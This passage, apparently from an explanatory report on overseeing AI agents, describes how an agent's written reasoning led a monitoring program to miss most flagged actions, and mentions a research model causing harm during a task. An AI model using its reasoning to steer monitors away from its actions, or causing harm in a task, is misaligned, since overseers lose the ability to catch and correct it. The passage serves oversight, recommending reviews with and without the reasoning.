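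An agent's explanation can also hide the decision from a reviewer. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it read them without the reasoning, but only about 1% when it read both, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. But the program would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model had not written about the harm it was causing. An overseer should therefore have the record reviewed both with and without the agent's reasoning, and look first at the actions that only one review flags.
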